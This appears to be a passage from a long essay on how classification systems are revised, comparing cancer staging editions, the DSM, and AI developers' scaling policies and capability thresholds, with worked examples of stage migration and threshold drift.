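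The UICC has kept to whole editions so far. Its committee discussed more flexible updates in 2025, but its publishing formats did not yet support them, so revisions for colorectal and mouth cancers that were still in development had to wait for 2027. The two organisations published on the same schedule from 1997 until the AJCC changed its own. Their numbering is now easy to confuse, because a record marked only "ninth" could refer to the UICC's ninth edition, a single book from 2025, or to the AJCC's Version 9, a series of updates that began in 2021.

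### Breast cancer and a commercial gene test

The AJCC's eighth edition changed what a breast cancer stage means. Earlier editions based the stage on the tumour's size and spread. The eighth added the tumour's grade and three proteins, the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2, which help doctors predict whether particular drugs will work. JONS's *New Updates to AJCC Staging with Release of 8th Edition* describes this as part of a move from a "population-based" approach to a more "personalized" one.

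The AJCC also let the result of a commercial test change a patient's stage. Oncotype DX, then sold by the American company Genomic Health, measures the activity of 21 genes in a tumour and gives a score from 0 to 100. By size and spread alone, a patient with a 4-centimetre tumour and no cancer in her lymph nodes is in stage IIA. If the tumour has oestrogen receptors, no excess of HER2 and a score below 11, the eighth edition puts her in stage IA. The evidence came from a trial in which 1,626 women with low scores took hormone treatment without chemotherapy. After five years, about 99% of them had had no recurrence in a distant organ. Other companies sold similar tests, but the AJCC judged the evidence for them weaker and did not let them change the stage.

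Anna Weiss and colleagues tested the new breast cancer stages on 3,327 patients at a Texas cancer centre and more than 50,000 in California. In both groups, the new stages predicted deaths from the disease more accurately than the old ones. More than half of the patients had a different stage under the new system.

The AJCC soon had to correct the system because the manual had a single table for the new stages, whether or not the patient had already had surgery. It replaced that table with two, one for staging before surgery and one for staging afterwards. The American College of Surgeons dates the updated breast chapter March 13, 2018, less than three months after the edition took effect. Studies of the first table, including the one by Weiss and colleagues, no longer described the rules in force.

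American hospitals adopted the new stages. The AJCC advised doctors to keep using tumor size and spread where laboratories do not routinely test for the three proteins, and the UICC left those tests out of its breast cancer stages. An American and a European researcher can therefore both report survival in "stage II breast cancer" and mean different groups of patients.

### Endometrial cancer: too much, too soon?

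The International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) stages cancers of the female reproductive organs and has an agreement with the UICC and the AJCC to keep their three systems compatible. The arrangement worked well for cancer of the vulva. The American College of Surgeons' *2024 AJCC Staging* (2024) reports that the AJCC supplied data to FIGO, took part in the decisions and then based its own update on the result.

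FIGO's 2023 system for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, met much more resistance. The 2009 version relied on how far the tumour had spread. The new one also uses the tumour's type, its grade and the amount of cancer in nearby small vessels, and it adds a molecular class if the laboratory can do the tests. Tumours with mutations in a gene called POLE have an excellent outlook, and those with an abnormal form of the protein p53 have a poor one.

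Under FIGO's 2009 rules, a low-grade womb cancer of the most common type was stage IA if it had grown less than halfway through the muscle of the womb and no further. Under the 2023 rules, the same cancer is IA2 if no molecular tests are done, IA if tests find a POLE mutation and IIC if they find abnormal p53. FIGO encourages the tests but does not require them, because many hospitals cannot afford them. Two hospitals with identical patients can therefore report different numbers of stage II cancers if only one tests for p53.

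A group of specialists led by the pathologist Glenn McCluggage asked in the title of a 2024 article whether the system was "too much, too soon". They objected that it was complex, departed from staging by extent of spread and relied on features that pathologists do not judge consistently. Its defenders could point to a study in which researchers at three European centres restaged 519 patients. More than a quarter changed stage, and the new stages separated patients with different outcomes more clearly than the old ones.

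The dispute is partly about what a stage is for. A doctor choosing treatment for one patient needs the p53 result but can use it whether or not it affects the stage. Registries need a stage to mean the same thing in every hospital. McCluggage and colleagues have the stronger case where registries are concerned, because FIGO could have given doctors the same information by reporting the molecular class beside an unchanged stage. European specialist societies added the 2023 system to their treatment guidelines, while US registries kept using the AJCC's eighth edition, which follows FIGO's 2009 rules.

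### Revising the DSM without a new edition

The American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5 in 2013, 19 years after the previous full revision. The association replaced the Roman numerals of earlier editions with an Arabic numeral so that it could number later updates 5.1, 5.2 and so on. It never used the decimals, and it called its 2022 update DSM-5-TR, for "text revision".

Since about 2017, the American Psychiatric Association has let anyone propose a change to its diagnostic manual through its website at any time. A steering committee checks whether the proposal has enough evidence of validity, reliability and usefulness to clinicians. If it does, a committee of specialists reviews it and the association invites public comment. The association's Assembly and Board of Trustees then vote on it.

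Prolonged grief disorder entered the manual this way. It applies to adults whose intense grief continues at least a year after a death and seriously disrupts their lives. Two research groups had developed competing criteria, and the steering committee brought them together to agree on a single set. The trustees approved the diagnosis, which appeared in DSM-5-TR. The procedure suits changes like this one, which concern a single condition that researchers have studied for years, but is less suited to questions about the whole manual, such as whether diagnoses should be categories at all, because no single proposal can settle them.

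The association took up those larger questions in January 2026, when the American Journal of Psychiatry published five papers by a committee planning the next manual. Maria Oquendo, a former president of the association, chaired the committee, which proposed recording biological markers, daily functioning and social circumstances alongside the diagnosis, and letting clinicians start with a broad category and narrow it as they learn more. It also suggested renaming the book the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual.

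The committee can partly answer Ghaemi and Ruffalo's complaint that its plans neglect validity. Its papers set out a strategy, not draft criteria, and it acknowledges that hardly any biological markers are ready for clinical use. It could still have explained how it would decide which diagnoses to remove, since that belongs in a strategy. The flexible categories are more promising because clinicians often disagree about a patient after a single interview, and a broad first diagnosis would let them record what they know without guessing the rest. The new name is harder to defend while clinicians using the manual agree so poorly on depression.

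### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. The latest version listed on December 2 was 3.4, which replaced 3.3 in July 2026. The UICC has published nine editions of its manual since 1968.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
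| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that one security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite |
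| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and changed the rules for risk reports |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

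Outsiders have no formal way to propose a change, but they can have some influence. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out that its phrase about doubling the rate of progress could mean two things. Anthropic fixed the wording in version 3.1, five weeks later. A cancer specialist who found a similar ambiguity in a printed staging manual might have waited years for the next edition.

For most of the smaller updates, Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked. In May 2026 its website had redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and Anthropic later added one for 3.4. The website had none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, although 2.0 and 3.0 made the largest changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, so readers would get more help from a table that matched each old commitment with its replacement or noted that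 Anthropic had dropped it.

Anthropic's version numbers do not show whether a revision could change a model's rating. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 each raised the number by the same amount, but 3.2 affected only reviews and briefings, while 3.3 rewrote a threshold. Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates", although it added a threshold. The four classes of correction used by the AJCC are clearer, because the AJCC defines a critical change as one that can affect the stage.

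Anthropic gives reasons for most changes, some of them candid. When it published version 2.0, it reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The new version extended the deadline to six months, because frequent deadlines had pushed teams to run tests when they could have been improving them. The argument is reasonable and the delay was trivial, but the company was relaxing a rule that it had written and then broken, and no outside body had to agree that the new interval was safe.

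Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which they would more likely do with clever prompts than by stealing the model. Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The argument may be correct, but outsiders had about a week to examine it before the weaker standard applied to a product.

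A policy binds a company less if the company can easily revise it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself more tightly. The UICC does not have this problem, because defining stage III involves no promise about its own conduct. When Anthropic changes a threshold, it changes both a definition and a promise, and evidence that justifies the new definition may not justify changing the promise.

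### OpenAI and Google revise less often

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version replaced four risk levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks to track. The revision that OpenAI promised while dealing with Astra's cyber abilities was a response to that particular model. A cancer staging committee would rarely revise its rules because of one patient, but a developer may have only one model near its highest threshold.

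*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares how OpenAI and Anthropic control their thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision and publish their reasons for a change afterwards. Anthropic also decides internally, but it keeps a public changelog and has said it wants independent reviews of its risk reports. The paper finds that neither company gives the affected public a role in revising thresholds or deciding whether a model has crossed one.

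Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, or about every seven to nine months. The September 2025 version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Google announced both 2025 revisions in blog posts that summarised the main changes. Anthropic's changelog and redlines give outsiders a fuller record, because the writer of a summary chooses what to leave out.

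Frequent revision can be reasonable, because AI models change faster than tumours do and a threshold that fitted the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026. But nine versions in less than three years make it hard to tell whether a new model received a different rating because it was more capable or because the rule had changed.

### Who revises the Levels of AGI?

The one visible change of name in the Levels of AGI is at Level 4, which was "Virtuoso" in the version that Morris and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024 and became "Exceptional" in the September 2025 revision. Its number and cut-point stayed the same. Not all later papers have adopted the new name. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) still lists the level as "virtuoso", while *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a survey of ways to measure AI systems, uses "Exceptional".

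Changing a name is harmless as long as the number stays the same. But the 2025 revision kept the example systems from September 2023, so readers of the latest version still find the early ChatGPT at Level 1 and no newer chatbot to compare it with. Morris and colleagues had wanted the test behind the levels to be a "living benchmark", with a way for people to propose new tasks and agree on them, but they did not specify who would have to agree.

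*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the Levels of AGI scheme has no established procedure for changing its levels or choosing its tests, and rates the scheme's stability as only partial. The highest rating requires a scheme to fix its threshold in advance, keep a record of changes, apply revisions only to later results, and keep earlier results interpretable.

The last of these conditions is hard to meet even with a careful procedure. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. When systems began to solve the first version with large amounts of computation, Chollet's group released a harder one, gave it a new version number and publicly explained the change. The same comparison rates that conduct well but still marks the benchmark down for stability, because scores on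 the two versions cannot be compared directly. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in the new version, but that figure does not show how much better it was than the systems that had mastered the old one.

According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that the Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, allows only two kinds of system, narrow and general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. In oncology, an expert panel would have to accept or reject such a proposal, but this one became another published scale. Burnell and colleagues describe the Levels of AGI as a first step and propose a separate framework, without saying whether the levels remain in force.

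### What AI developers could borrow

AI developers could easily copy the UICC's process for outside proposals. A developer could publish a form that asks for the exact change, the evidence for it and the models it would affect, and promise a written answer within a few months. The association that publishes the DSM accepts proposals this way but makes the final decision itself. Some evidence about dangerous abilities would have to stay confidential, but a developer could still report how many proposals it received and which it adopted. Finding reviewers who know enough and do not depend on the company for work would be harder. Anthropic already requires this independence of the outsiders who review its risk reports, and it could ask them to review changes to its thresholds too.

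The AJCC's approach to effective dates would need more adjustment for AI developers. It makes everyone wait until January because thousands of hospitals have to switch together. A developer has no such reason for delay, and waiting months to tighten a threshold after discovering a new danger would be reckless. Advance notice makes more sense when a rule is loosened, because the company may be about to benefit from the change. A developer could therefore apply stricter rules at once but publish looser ones at least 60 days before using them. Anthropic would then have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the older security standard or wait.

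Developers could also state their evidence more fully. The lung cancer committee published the number of patients behind each change and their survival, so critics could see that some changes depended on fewer than a hundred people. Anthropic's changelog gives arguments but little data. Anthropic could report which tests or trials showed that the old wording of its biological weapons threshold missed the danger the company had in mind. If the change rested on expert judgement alone, Anthropic could say so.

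Regrading old cases under new rules would probably help outsiders most. Researchers can restage a cancer patient decades later if the hospital recorded the tumour's size and the affected nodes, as the Korean hospital did when the ninth edition came out. Similarly, before the United States adopted a new list of causes of death in 1999, statisticians coded deaths from 1996 under both the old and new lists, which showed how much of any later rise or fall in deaths from a given cause was due to the change of list.

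A developer that rewrote a threshold could judge its last five models under both the old and new versions and publish both sets of verdicts. If no verdict changed, readers would have some reason to accept that the new wording was only a clarification. If one did, they could see which model was affected and ask why. Anthropic partly does this already, since each of its risk reports covers all the models it offers to the public at the time and discusses whether they have crossed the current thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But the policy does not require the company to show how it would have judged the same models under the old wording.

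A developer can regrade a model only if it has kept either the model or complete records of the original tests, like the slides a pathologist keeps. Storing the model and testing it again costs money but gives the best comparison. A record that lists only "below the threshold" is of little use once the threshold has moved, just as a patient cannot be restaged from a chart that lists only "stage II".

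## How regrading changes the statistics when no case has changed

When a committee redraws the boundary between two stages, or a hospital buys a better scanner, some patients change stage even though their disease has not changed. Average survival can then rise in every stage without anyone living longer. Oncologists call the movement stage migration and its effect on the averages the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke credited to the American comedian that migrants who left Oklahoma for California in the 1930s raised the average intelligence of both states.

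### How both averages can rise

In a hypothetical group of seven cancer patients, four are in an early stage and three in a late one. A new scan finds a small metastasis in one early-stage patient, who will live for 20 months, so the doctor reclassifies that patient as late-stage.

| | Early stage, months survived | Mean | Late stage, months survived | Mean | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
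| Old scan | 60, 50, 40, 20 | 42.5 | 10, 6, 2 | 6 | 26.9 |
| New scan | 60, 50, 40 | 50 | 20, 10, 6, 2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |

More generally, suppose the early stage has n patients who survive a months on average, and the late stage has m patients who survive b months. If a patient who survives x months moves from the early stage to the late one, the new means are

early: (na − x) / (n − 1) = a + (a − x) / (n − 1)

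late: (mb + x) / (m + 1) = b + (x − b) / (m + 1)

Moving a patient with survival time x from the early stage to the late stage raises the early mean if x is less than the old early mean, a, and raises the late mean if x is more than the old late mean, b. Both means therefore rise when x lies between b and a. The mean for all the patients stays the same because it does not depend on anyone's stage. Both stage means can rise without changing it because the late stage, where survival is shorter, now has four of the seven patients instead of three.

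Both means can rise even if the patient who moves is not the sickest in the early stage. Moving the patient who lives for 40 months would also raise them, to 43.3 and 14.5 months, but moving the one who lives for 50 months would lower the early mean to 40.

A new grading rule can have the same effect as a new scan because, as Stander and Stander point out in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, changing a group's definition amounts to moving its members.

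### Lung cancer in two periods

The name comes from *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985), which compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients were more likely to survive for six months, both overall and within each of the three main stages. But doctors in 1977 also had many new imaging procedures, which revealed metastases that nobody would have found in the earlier period, so the higher survival rates did not necessarily mean that treatment had improved.

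Stage migration can explain better survival within each stage, but not in the group as a whole. Feinstein and colleagues explained the overall improvement by a second cause, which they called a zero-time shift. Doctors count survival from a starting date, such as diagnosis or first treatment, and better tests can make that date earlier. Suppose a man develops symptoms, gets a diagnosis in February and dies in June, four months later. If a scan had found the tumour the previous September and he had still died on the same day, his recorded survival would have been nine months and he would have counted as a success.

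The researchers then grouped both sets of patients by their symptoms, which a new scanner cannot change. Grouped this way, patients in the two periods had similar survival. This is strong evidence that most of the apparent progress came from the tests, although a six-month follow-up would miss any treatment benefit that appeared later.

Feinstein's group later removed the zero-time shift by staging the same patients twice, once with only the older kinds of test and once with all available data. *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* (Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999) reports the results for two versions of the staging system.

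| Version | Stage | Alive after 6 months, staged with old tests | Alive after 6 months, staged with all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | I | 83% | 89% |
| | II | 61% | 62% |
| | III | 39% | 44% |
| Five stages | I | 83% | 89% |
| | II | 62% | 67% |
| | IIIA | 52% | 57% |
| | IIIB | 37% | 45% |

In the three-stage version, 15% of patients moved from stages I and II to stage III. In the five-stage version, which has more boundaries between stages, 25% changed stage. Median survival in stage I of the five-stage version rose from 31.6 to 46.9 months, an apparent gain that came entirely from information about the patients.

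A more careful search with the same equipment can also move patients to a different stage. Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, reviewed an American requirement that surgeons removing a lung cancer sample lymph nodes from at least four stations. Surgeons who sample more nodes find more hidden disease, and the patients who have it are no longer classed as node-negative. Early registry studies found that node-negative patients lived longer when surgeons removed more nodes, but stage migration would produce that result even if the extra surgery helped nobody.

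One cancer centre's records allow a fairer comparison because they include the stage doctors assigned before surgery, which the surgeon's search could not affect. The stage rose after surgery in 21% of patients whose operations met the standard and 13% of other patients. But among patients in stage I or II before surgery, overall survival did not differ significantly between the two groups. Androutsopoulou and colleagues caution that the centre's surgeons were probably thorough even when they missed the standard, which would make a real benefit harder to see.

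### Old prostate biopsies, new scores

Pathologists can change how they grade without any new equipment. In a 2005 study by Peter Albertsen, a urologist at the University of Connecticut, and colleagues, pathologists reread prostate biopsies from the early 1990s without knowing the original Gleason scores. According to UConn Health, pathologists calculate a score by rating the pattern that covers most of the cancer from 1 to 5, rating the pattern in the rest the same way, and adding the two numbers. By the time of the study, pathologists almost never gave a pattern a 1 and rarely gave a 2, so most scores were 6 or higher.

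On rereading, 55% of the biopsies received a higher score, and the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Adjusted for score, the death rate from prostate cancer appeared 28% lower with the new readings than with the old ones, even though both calculations used the same men and the same deaths.

Statisticians make this kind of adjustment to compare groups with different mixes of mild and severe cases, but here it caused the error. Suppose that 100 men have low scores, of whom 10 die, and 100 have high scores, of whom 40 die. A pathologist rereads the slides and moves 50 men from the low group to the high one, including 8 who die. The death rate falls from 10% to 4% (2 of 50) in the low group and from 40% to 32% (48 of 150) in the high group. A statistician who gives the two groups equal weight, to match the original mix, gets an overall death rate of 25% with the old scores and 18% with the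 new ones. These invented figures reproduce the 28% fall, even though 50 of the 200 men die under either set of scores.

A surgeon could therefore have tried a useless new operation on men given a Gleason score of 7 in 2004, compared them with men given a 7 in 1991, and reported a success. In Urology Times' *Decade long gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen advised anyone comparing patients with historical ones to have the old slides reread "because the yardstick has changed". He likened the shift to inflation.

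### When a new edition moves the patients

Reid, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2011) measured the effect of new written rules in *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*. They restaged 202 patients in South Wales who had had surgery for oesophageal cancer, using the seventh edition of the TNM rules in place of the sixth. The stage changed for 24 patients (11.9%), of whom 20 moved from stage II to stage I and four moved from stage II to stage III.

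| Stage | Patients, 6th edition | Alive after 5 years | Patients, 7th edition | Alive after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 23 | 78.3% | 43 | 62.2% |
| II | 80 | 46.3% | 56 | 50.7% |
| III | 93 | 18.3% | 97 | 17.6% |
| IV | 6 | 0% | 6 | 0% |

Survival fell by 16 percentage points in stage I and rose by four in stage II. These figures imply that about 44% of the 20 patients who moved from stage II to stage I lived for five years. That rate was far below the stage I average and slightly below the stage II average, so moving these patients lowered the first and raised the second. A hospital that changed editions and published only its stage I results would have seemed to be getting much worse.

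The seventh edition was still the better guide to prognosis. It took account of how many lymph nodes were affected, whereas the sixth recorded only whether any were. Reid and colleagues support the new rules but want every clinical trial to state which edition it used. They also report that British pathologists were still staging bowel cancer by the fifth edition more than a decade after its publication, because they doubted the evidence for the later changes. Staying with the fifth edition kept their figures comparable over time but made them harder to compare with those of other countries.

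Some revisions move far more patients. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* (Nittala, Mundra and colleagues, 2021) restaged 300 breast cancer patients in Mississippi under the AJCC's eighth edition, and 62% changed stage or substage.

### Three ways to check

The simplest way to check whether survival has really improved is to compare all patients, regardless of stage. In *Improved survival time trends in Hodgkin's lymphoma*, Koshy, Fairchild and colleagues (2016) studied 35,680 American patients with this cancer of the lymphatic system. Between 1983 and 2011, the share in stage I fell from 24% to 13%, while the share in stage II rose from 32% to 45%, so some of the improvement within those stages was probably due to stage migration. But five-year survival among all patients also rose, from 73% for those diagnosed in 1983 to 82% for those diagnosed in 2006, and moving patients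 between stages cannot change the overall survival rate.

The same check helps with comparisons between places. *Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks*, a guide to comparing cancer registries, warns that powerful imaging distorts survival by stage, though the resulting stage migration does not affect overall survival. Earlier diagnosis can still raise overall survival, as it did in Feinstein's lung cancer patients. Annual deaths from a cancer per 100,000 inhabitants avoid this problem too, because they do not depend on the date of diagnosis.

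Overall figures cannot show which patients benefited. Double coding, which means classifying the same cases under both the old and new rules, preserves that detail. Stander and Stander use data that Tan and colleagues collected on 3,147 breast cancer patients who were staged under both the fifth and sixth editions of the AJCC manual.

| Stage | Patients, 5th edition | Alive after 5 years | Patients, 6th edition | Alive after 5 years |
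|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 706 | 96.9% | 706 | 96.9% |
| II | 1,553 | 82.9% | 1,230 | 86.1% |
| III | 531 | 50.6% | 854 | 59.0% |
| IV | 357 | 14.4% | 357 | 12.6% |

The largest group to change stage was 323 patients who moved from stage II to stage III. The figures imply that about 71% of them lived at least five years. That rate is between the old averages for the two stages, so moving these patients raised both averages. Five-year survival across all four stages is 72.8% under either edition.

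Stander and Stander propose correcting later figures with such a table of moves. Of the patients in the old stage II, 79% stayed in stage II and 21% moved to stage III. Weighting the new survival rates by those shares gives 80.5% for the old stage II. This is closer to the true 82.9% than the uncorrected 86.1%, but it is too low because the patients who moved did better than the average patient in their new stage. A registry that records both the old and the new stage for each patient can calculate the old stage's survival rate directly.

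Double coding requires two sets of written rules. Pathologists had gradually changed how they read prostate biopsies, and they had no manual for reading a new slide as they would have in 1990. In such cases someone has to reread the old samples.

### The same error with AI incidents

The arithmetic also applies to AI systems sorted into capability levels. The examples below are inferences from it, not documented cases. Suppose seven systems have the following numbers of incidents per million conversations, and a better test then moves one of them up a level.

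| | Lower level, incident rates | Mean | Higher level, incident rates | Mean | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 1, 1, 2, 6 | 2.5 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Better test | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 6, 10, 12, 14 | 10.5 | 6.6 |

The average rate falls by almost half at the lower level and by an eighth at the higher one. A regulator who saw only these averages might conclude that safety measures were working at both levels, although no system has become safer.

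A precautionary policy can have the same effect as a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI have applied stricter safeguards to models that they could not confidently place below a threshold. If these borderline models cause more harm than most models below the threshold but less than those clearly above it, counting them in the higher group lowers the average harm in both groups.

The same error can affect refusal rates, where it can make safety seem to get worse. Suppose three models in a lower tier refuse 60%, 70% and 92% of dangerous requests, and two in a higher tier refuse 96% and 98%. If the developer moves the 92% model to the higher tier, the average falls from 74% to 65% in the lower tier and from 97% to 95.3% in the higher one, even though no model's own refusal rate has changed.

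Moving a model up a level can also change its behaviour, because the developer may have to add safeguards. Suppose the system with six incidents per million conversations moves up and its new safeguards reduce that to four. The average at the higher level then falls from 12 to 10. Reclassification accounts for 1.5 of that drop and the safeguards for 0.5. An analyst can separate the two effects by comparing that system's rate before and after the move, but not from the averages alone.

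To make this possible, incident records would need to include the exact version of the model and how much people used it, which they often omit. Analysts could then calculate an incident rate for all models together, which reclassification cannot change. For each rating, the developer should also record the date, the versions of the test and threshold, the detailed results and the safeguards in place. Rating the same models under both the old and new rules would show how many moved between levels, in a table like the one for breast cancer.

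Analysts could also group models by something that better tests cannot change, much as Feinstein grouped patients by symptoms. The amount of computation used in training would work, at least for models released at around the same time.

Companies that do not want to reveal how many people use their models could publish each model's monthly incident rate as a percentage of its rate in the first month after release. Outsiders could then see whether a model's own rate fell when the model changed level.

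## How thresholds drift

A single revision moves some cases across a boundary. Threshold drift happens when later revisions keep moving cases in the same direction, so that the category may end up covering far more or far fewer cases than it did at the start. Doctors mostly worry about threshold creep, in which a category widens until it includes people who would have been better off without a diagnosis. Critics of AI developers worry about the reverse, a threshold that rises as models approach it.

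### Three ways to widen a diagnosis

A committee can lower the written cut-point for a diagnosis. *The creation of the health consumer* reports that after expert committees did this in the United States in the 1990s, the number of people who could receive a diagnosis rose by 14% for diabetes, 35% for high blood pressure and 86% for high cholesterol, although nobody's readings had changed.

A more sensitive test can find more cases under an unchanged definition. In South Korea, clinics began selling cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside a national cancer screening programme. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that the country's rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis was 15 times higher in 2011 than in 1993, while the death rate had barely changed. Most of the extra cancers were small tumours that would probably never have caused harm.

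Assessors can also read the same words more generously. Official autism diagnoses rose steadily among Swedish children born between 1993 and 2002. But Lundström and colleagues (2015) found no rise in the share of children with marked autistic symptoms, as measured by a parent questionnaire that stayed the same throughout. The same research group later found that school-age children were getting the diagnosis with fewer symptoms than before, which suggests a looser reading, though some of the growth could have come from doctors finding children they had previously missed. Readings can also differ between countries. Boberg and colleagues recall a project from about fifty years ago that found American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones did.

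Anyone can spot a rewritten cut-point by comparing the old and new documents. But if people start applying the same cut-point more loosely, the documents stay the same, and the change can go unnoticed until someone rereads old cases, as Albertsen's team did with prostate biopsies.

### What DSM-5 widened

Two changes in DSM-5 drew most of the complaints about creep. The first loosened the criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). DSM-IV required that some symptoms had caused impairment before the age of 7. DSM-5 requires only that several symptoms were present before the age of 12, and it lets people aged 17 or over qualify with five symptoms of inattention or hyperactivity instead of six. The working group considered the age limit of 7 invalid and wanted to make it easier to diagnose adults, who often cannot remember how they behaved at 6.

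Researchers disagree about how many people the later age-of-onset limit added. Polanczyk and colleagues (2010) used data on 2,232 British children followed from early childhood, and found that the later limit would raise the share with ADHD by age 12 by only 0.1 percentage points. Vande Voort and colleagues (2014) studied Americans aged 12 to 15 and found that the share rose from 7.4% to 10.8%. The American study relied on parents' memories of when symptoms began, and parents often remember symptoms starting later than they did. A strict age limit therefore excludes many children because their parents misremember, and relaxing it includes many of them. The American figure is probably the better guide for ordinary clinics, where doctors also depend on memory.

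DSM-5 also removed the exclusion for grief. Under DSM-IV, clinicians were generally not to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death, unless the patient had severe signs such as suicidal thoughts or psychosis. DSM-5 has only a note that clinicians should use judgement to tell grief from depression. A person who has had low mood, poor sleep, little appetite, tiredness and trouble concentrating for two weeks after a funeral can now meet the criteria.

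Supporters of the change pointed out that depression after a death looks much like depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, for which DSM-IV made no exception. The psychiatric critic Jerome Wakefield agreed, but concluded that the exclusion should cover other losses as well. If a diagnosis is supposed to predict the course of an illness, the evidence favours Wakefield, at least for mild cases. Ramin Mojtabai (2011) followed people who had had a single, brief episode of depression after a bereavement, and found that they were no more likely to become depressed over the next three years than people who had never been depressed.

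### Which way do definitions usually move?

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) reviews the latest expert-panel publications that changed how doctors define or diagnose 14 common conditions. The conditions came from lists of the costliest diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States. Of the 16 publications, ten widened the definition, one narrowed it and five had an unclear effect. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur about 1% of the time.

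The panels widened definitions in several ways:

| Method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Naming an early or "pre-disease" state | Prehypertension; Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear |
| Lowering a threshold | Cholesterol (2002), ADHD, depression after bereavement, acid reflux |
| Adopting an earlier or more sensitive method of diagnosis | Heart attack, multiple sclerosis, rheumatoid arthritis, cholesterol (2012) |

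Only one panel narrowed a definition, bringing the cut-point for anaemia in kidney disease into line with the World Health Organization's. Six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms from their changes, usually in a sentence or two, and none assessed those harms rigorously. On most panels, a majority of members had financial ties to industry.

A wider definition is not necessarily worse. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* points out that people who learn early that they have high blood pressure can take medicine or change their habits. Moynihan and colleagues did not measure whether the wider definitions helped or harmed patients. They judged the direction of each change by reading the publications, without counting patients, and they selected conditions for which companies sell a lot of drugs. Their count is good evidence that panels for such conditions tend to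 widen definitions, but it does not show how large the effect is or whether it extends to the rest of medicine.

Psychiatry has a more direct test. In *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM* (2020), the psychologists Fabiano and Haslam pooled more than a hundred studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people under two consecutive editions of the manual. For each comparison, they divided the number of people who qualified under the newer edition by the number who qualified under the older one, so a ratio of 1.10 would mean that 10% more people qualified. They found no overall loosening from DSM-III to DSM-5. Some diagnoses, including ADHD, became easier to get, but others became harder, including autism in DSM-5.

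This is double coding, so it measures changes in the written criteria but cannot detect whether assessors apply them more generously over the years. It also leaves out disorders that are new to the manual, since they have no earlier criteria to compare. The average ratio gives every disorder equal weight, however many people have it. Suppose a revision diagnoses 10% more people with a disorder that affects a tenth of the population, and 10% fewer with one that affects a hundredth. The average ratio is 1, but an extra 0.9% of the population now qualifies for a diagnosis.

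The most popular argument for creep in psychiatry, that the number of diagnoses has grown, is weaker than either study. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* puts the number at 106 in the first DSM and 365 in the 2000 revision of the fourth. Mark Zimmerman and Robert Spitzer replied that almost all of the increase came from describing existing conditions more specifically. Splitting one disorder into five adds four diagnoses but doesn't necessarily increase the number of people diagnosed. *The DSM*, a critical review, makes a better argument about DSM-5, which kept the number of disorders about the same but changed the criteria for some of them. The review estimates that this could increase some diagnoses by up to 28%. Fabiano and Haslam's result is compatible with that, as long as other diagnoses shrank.

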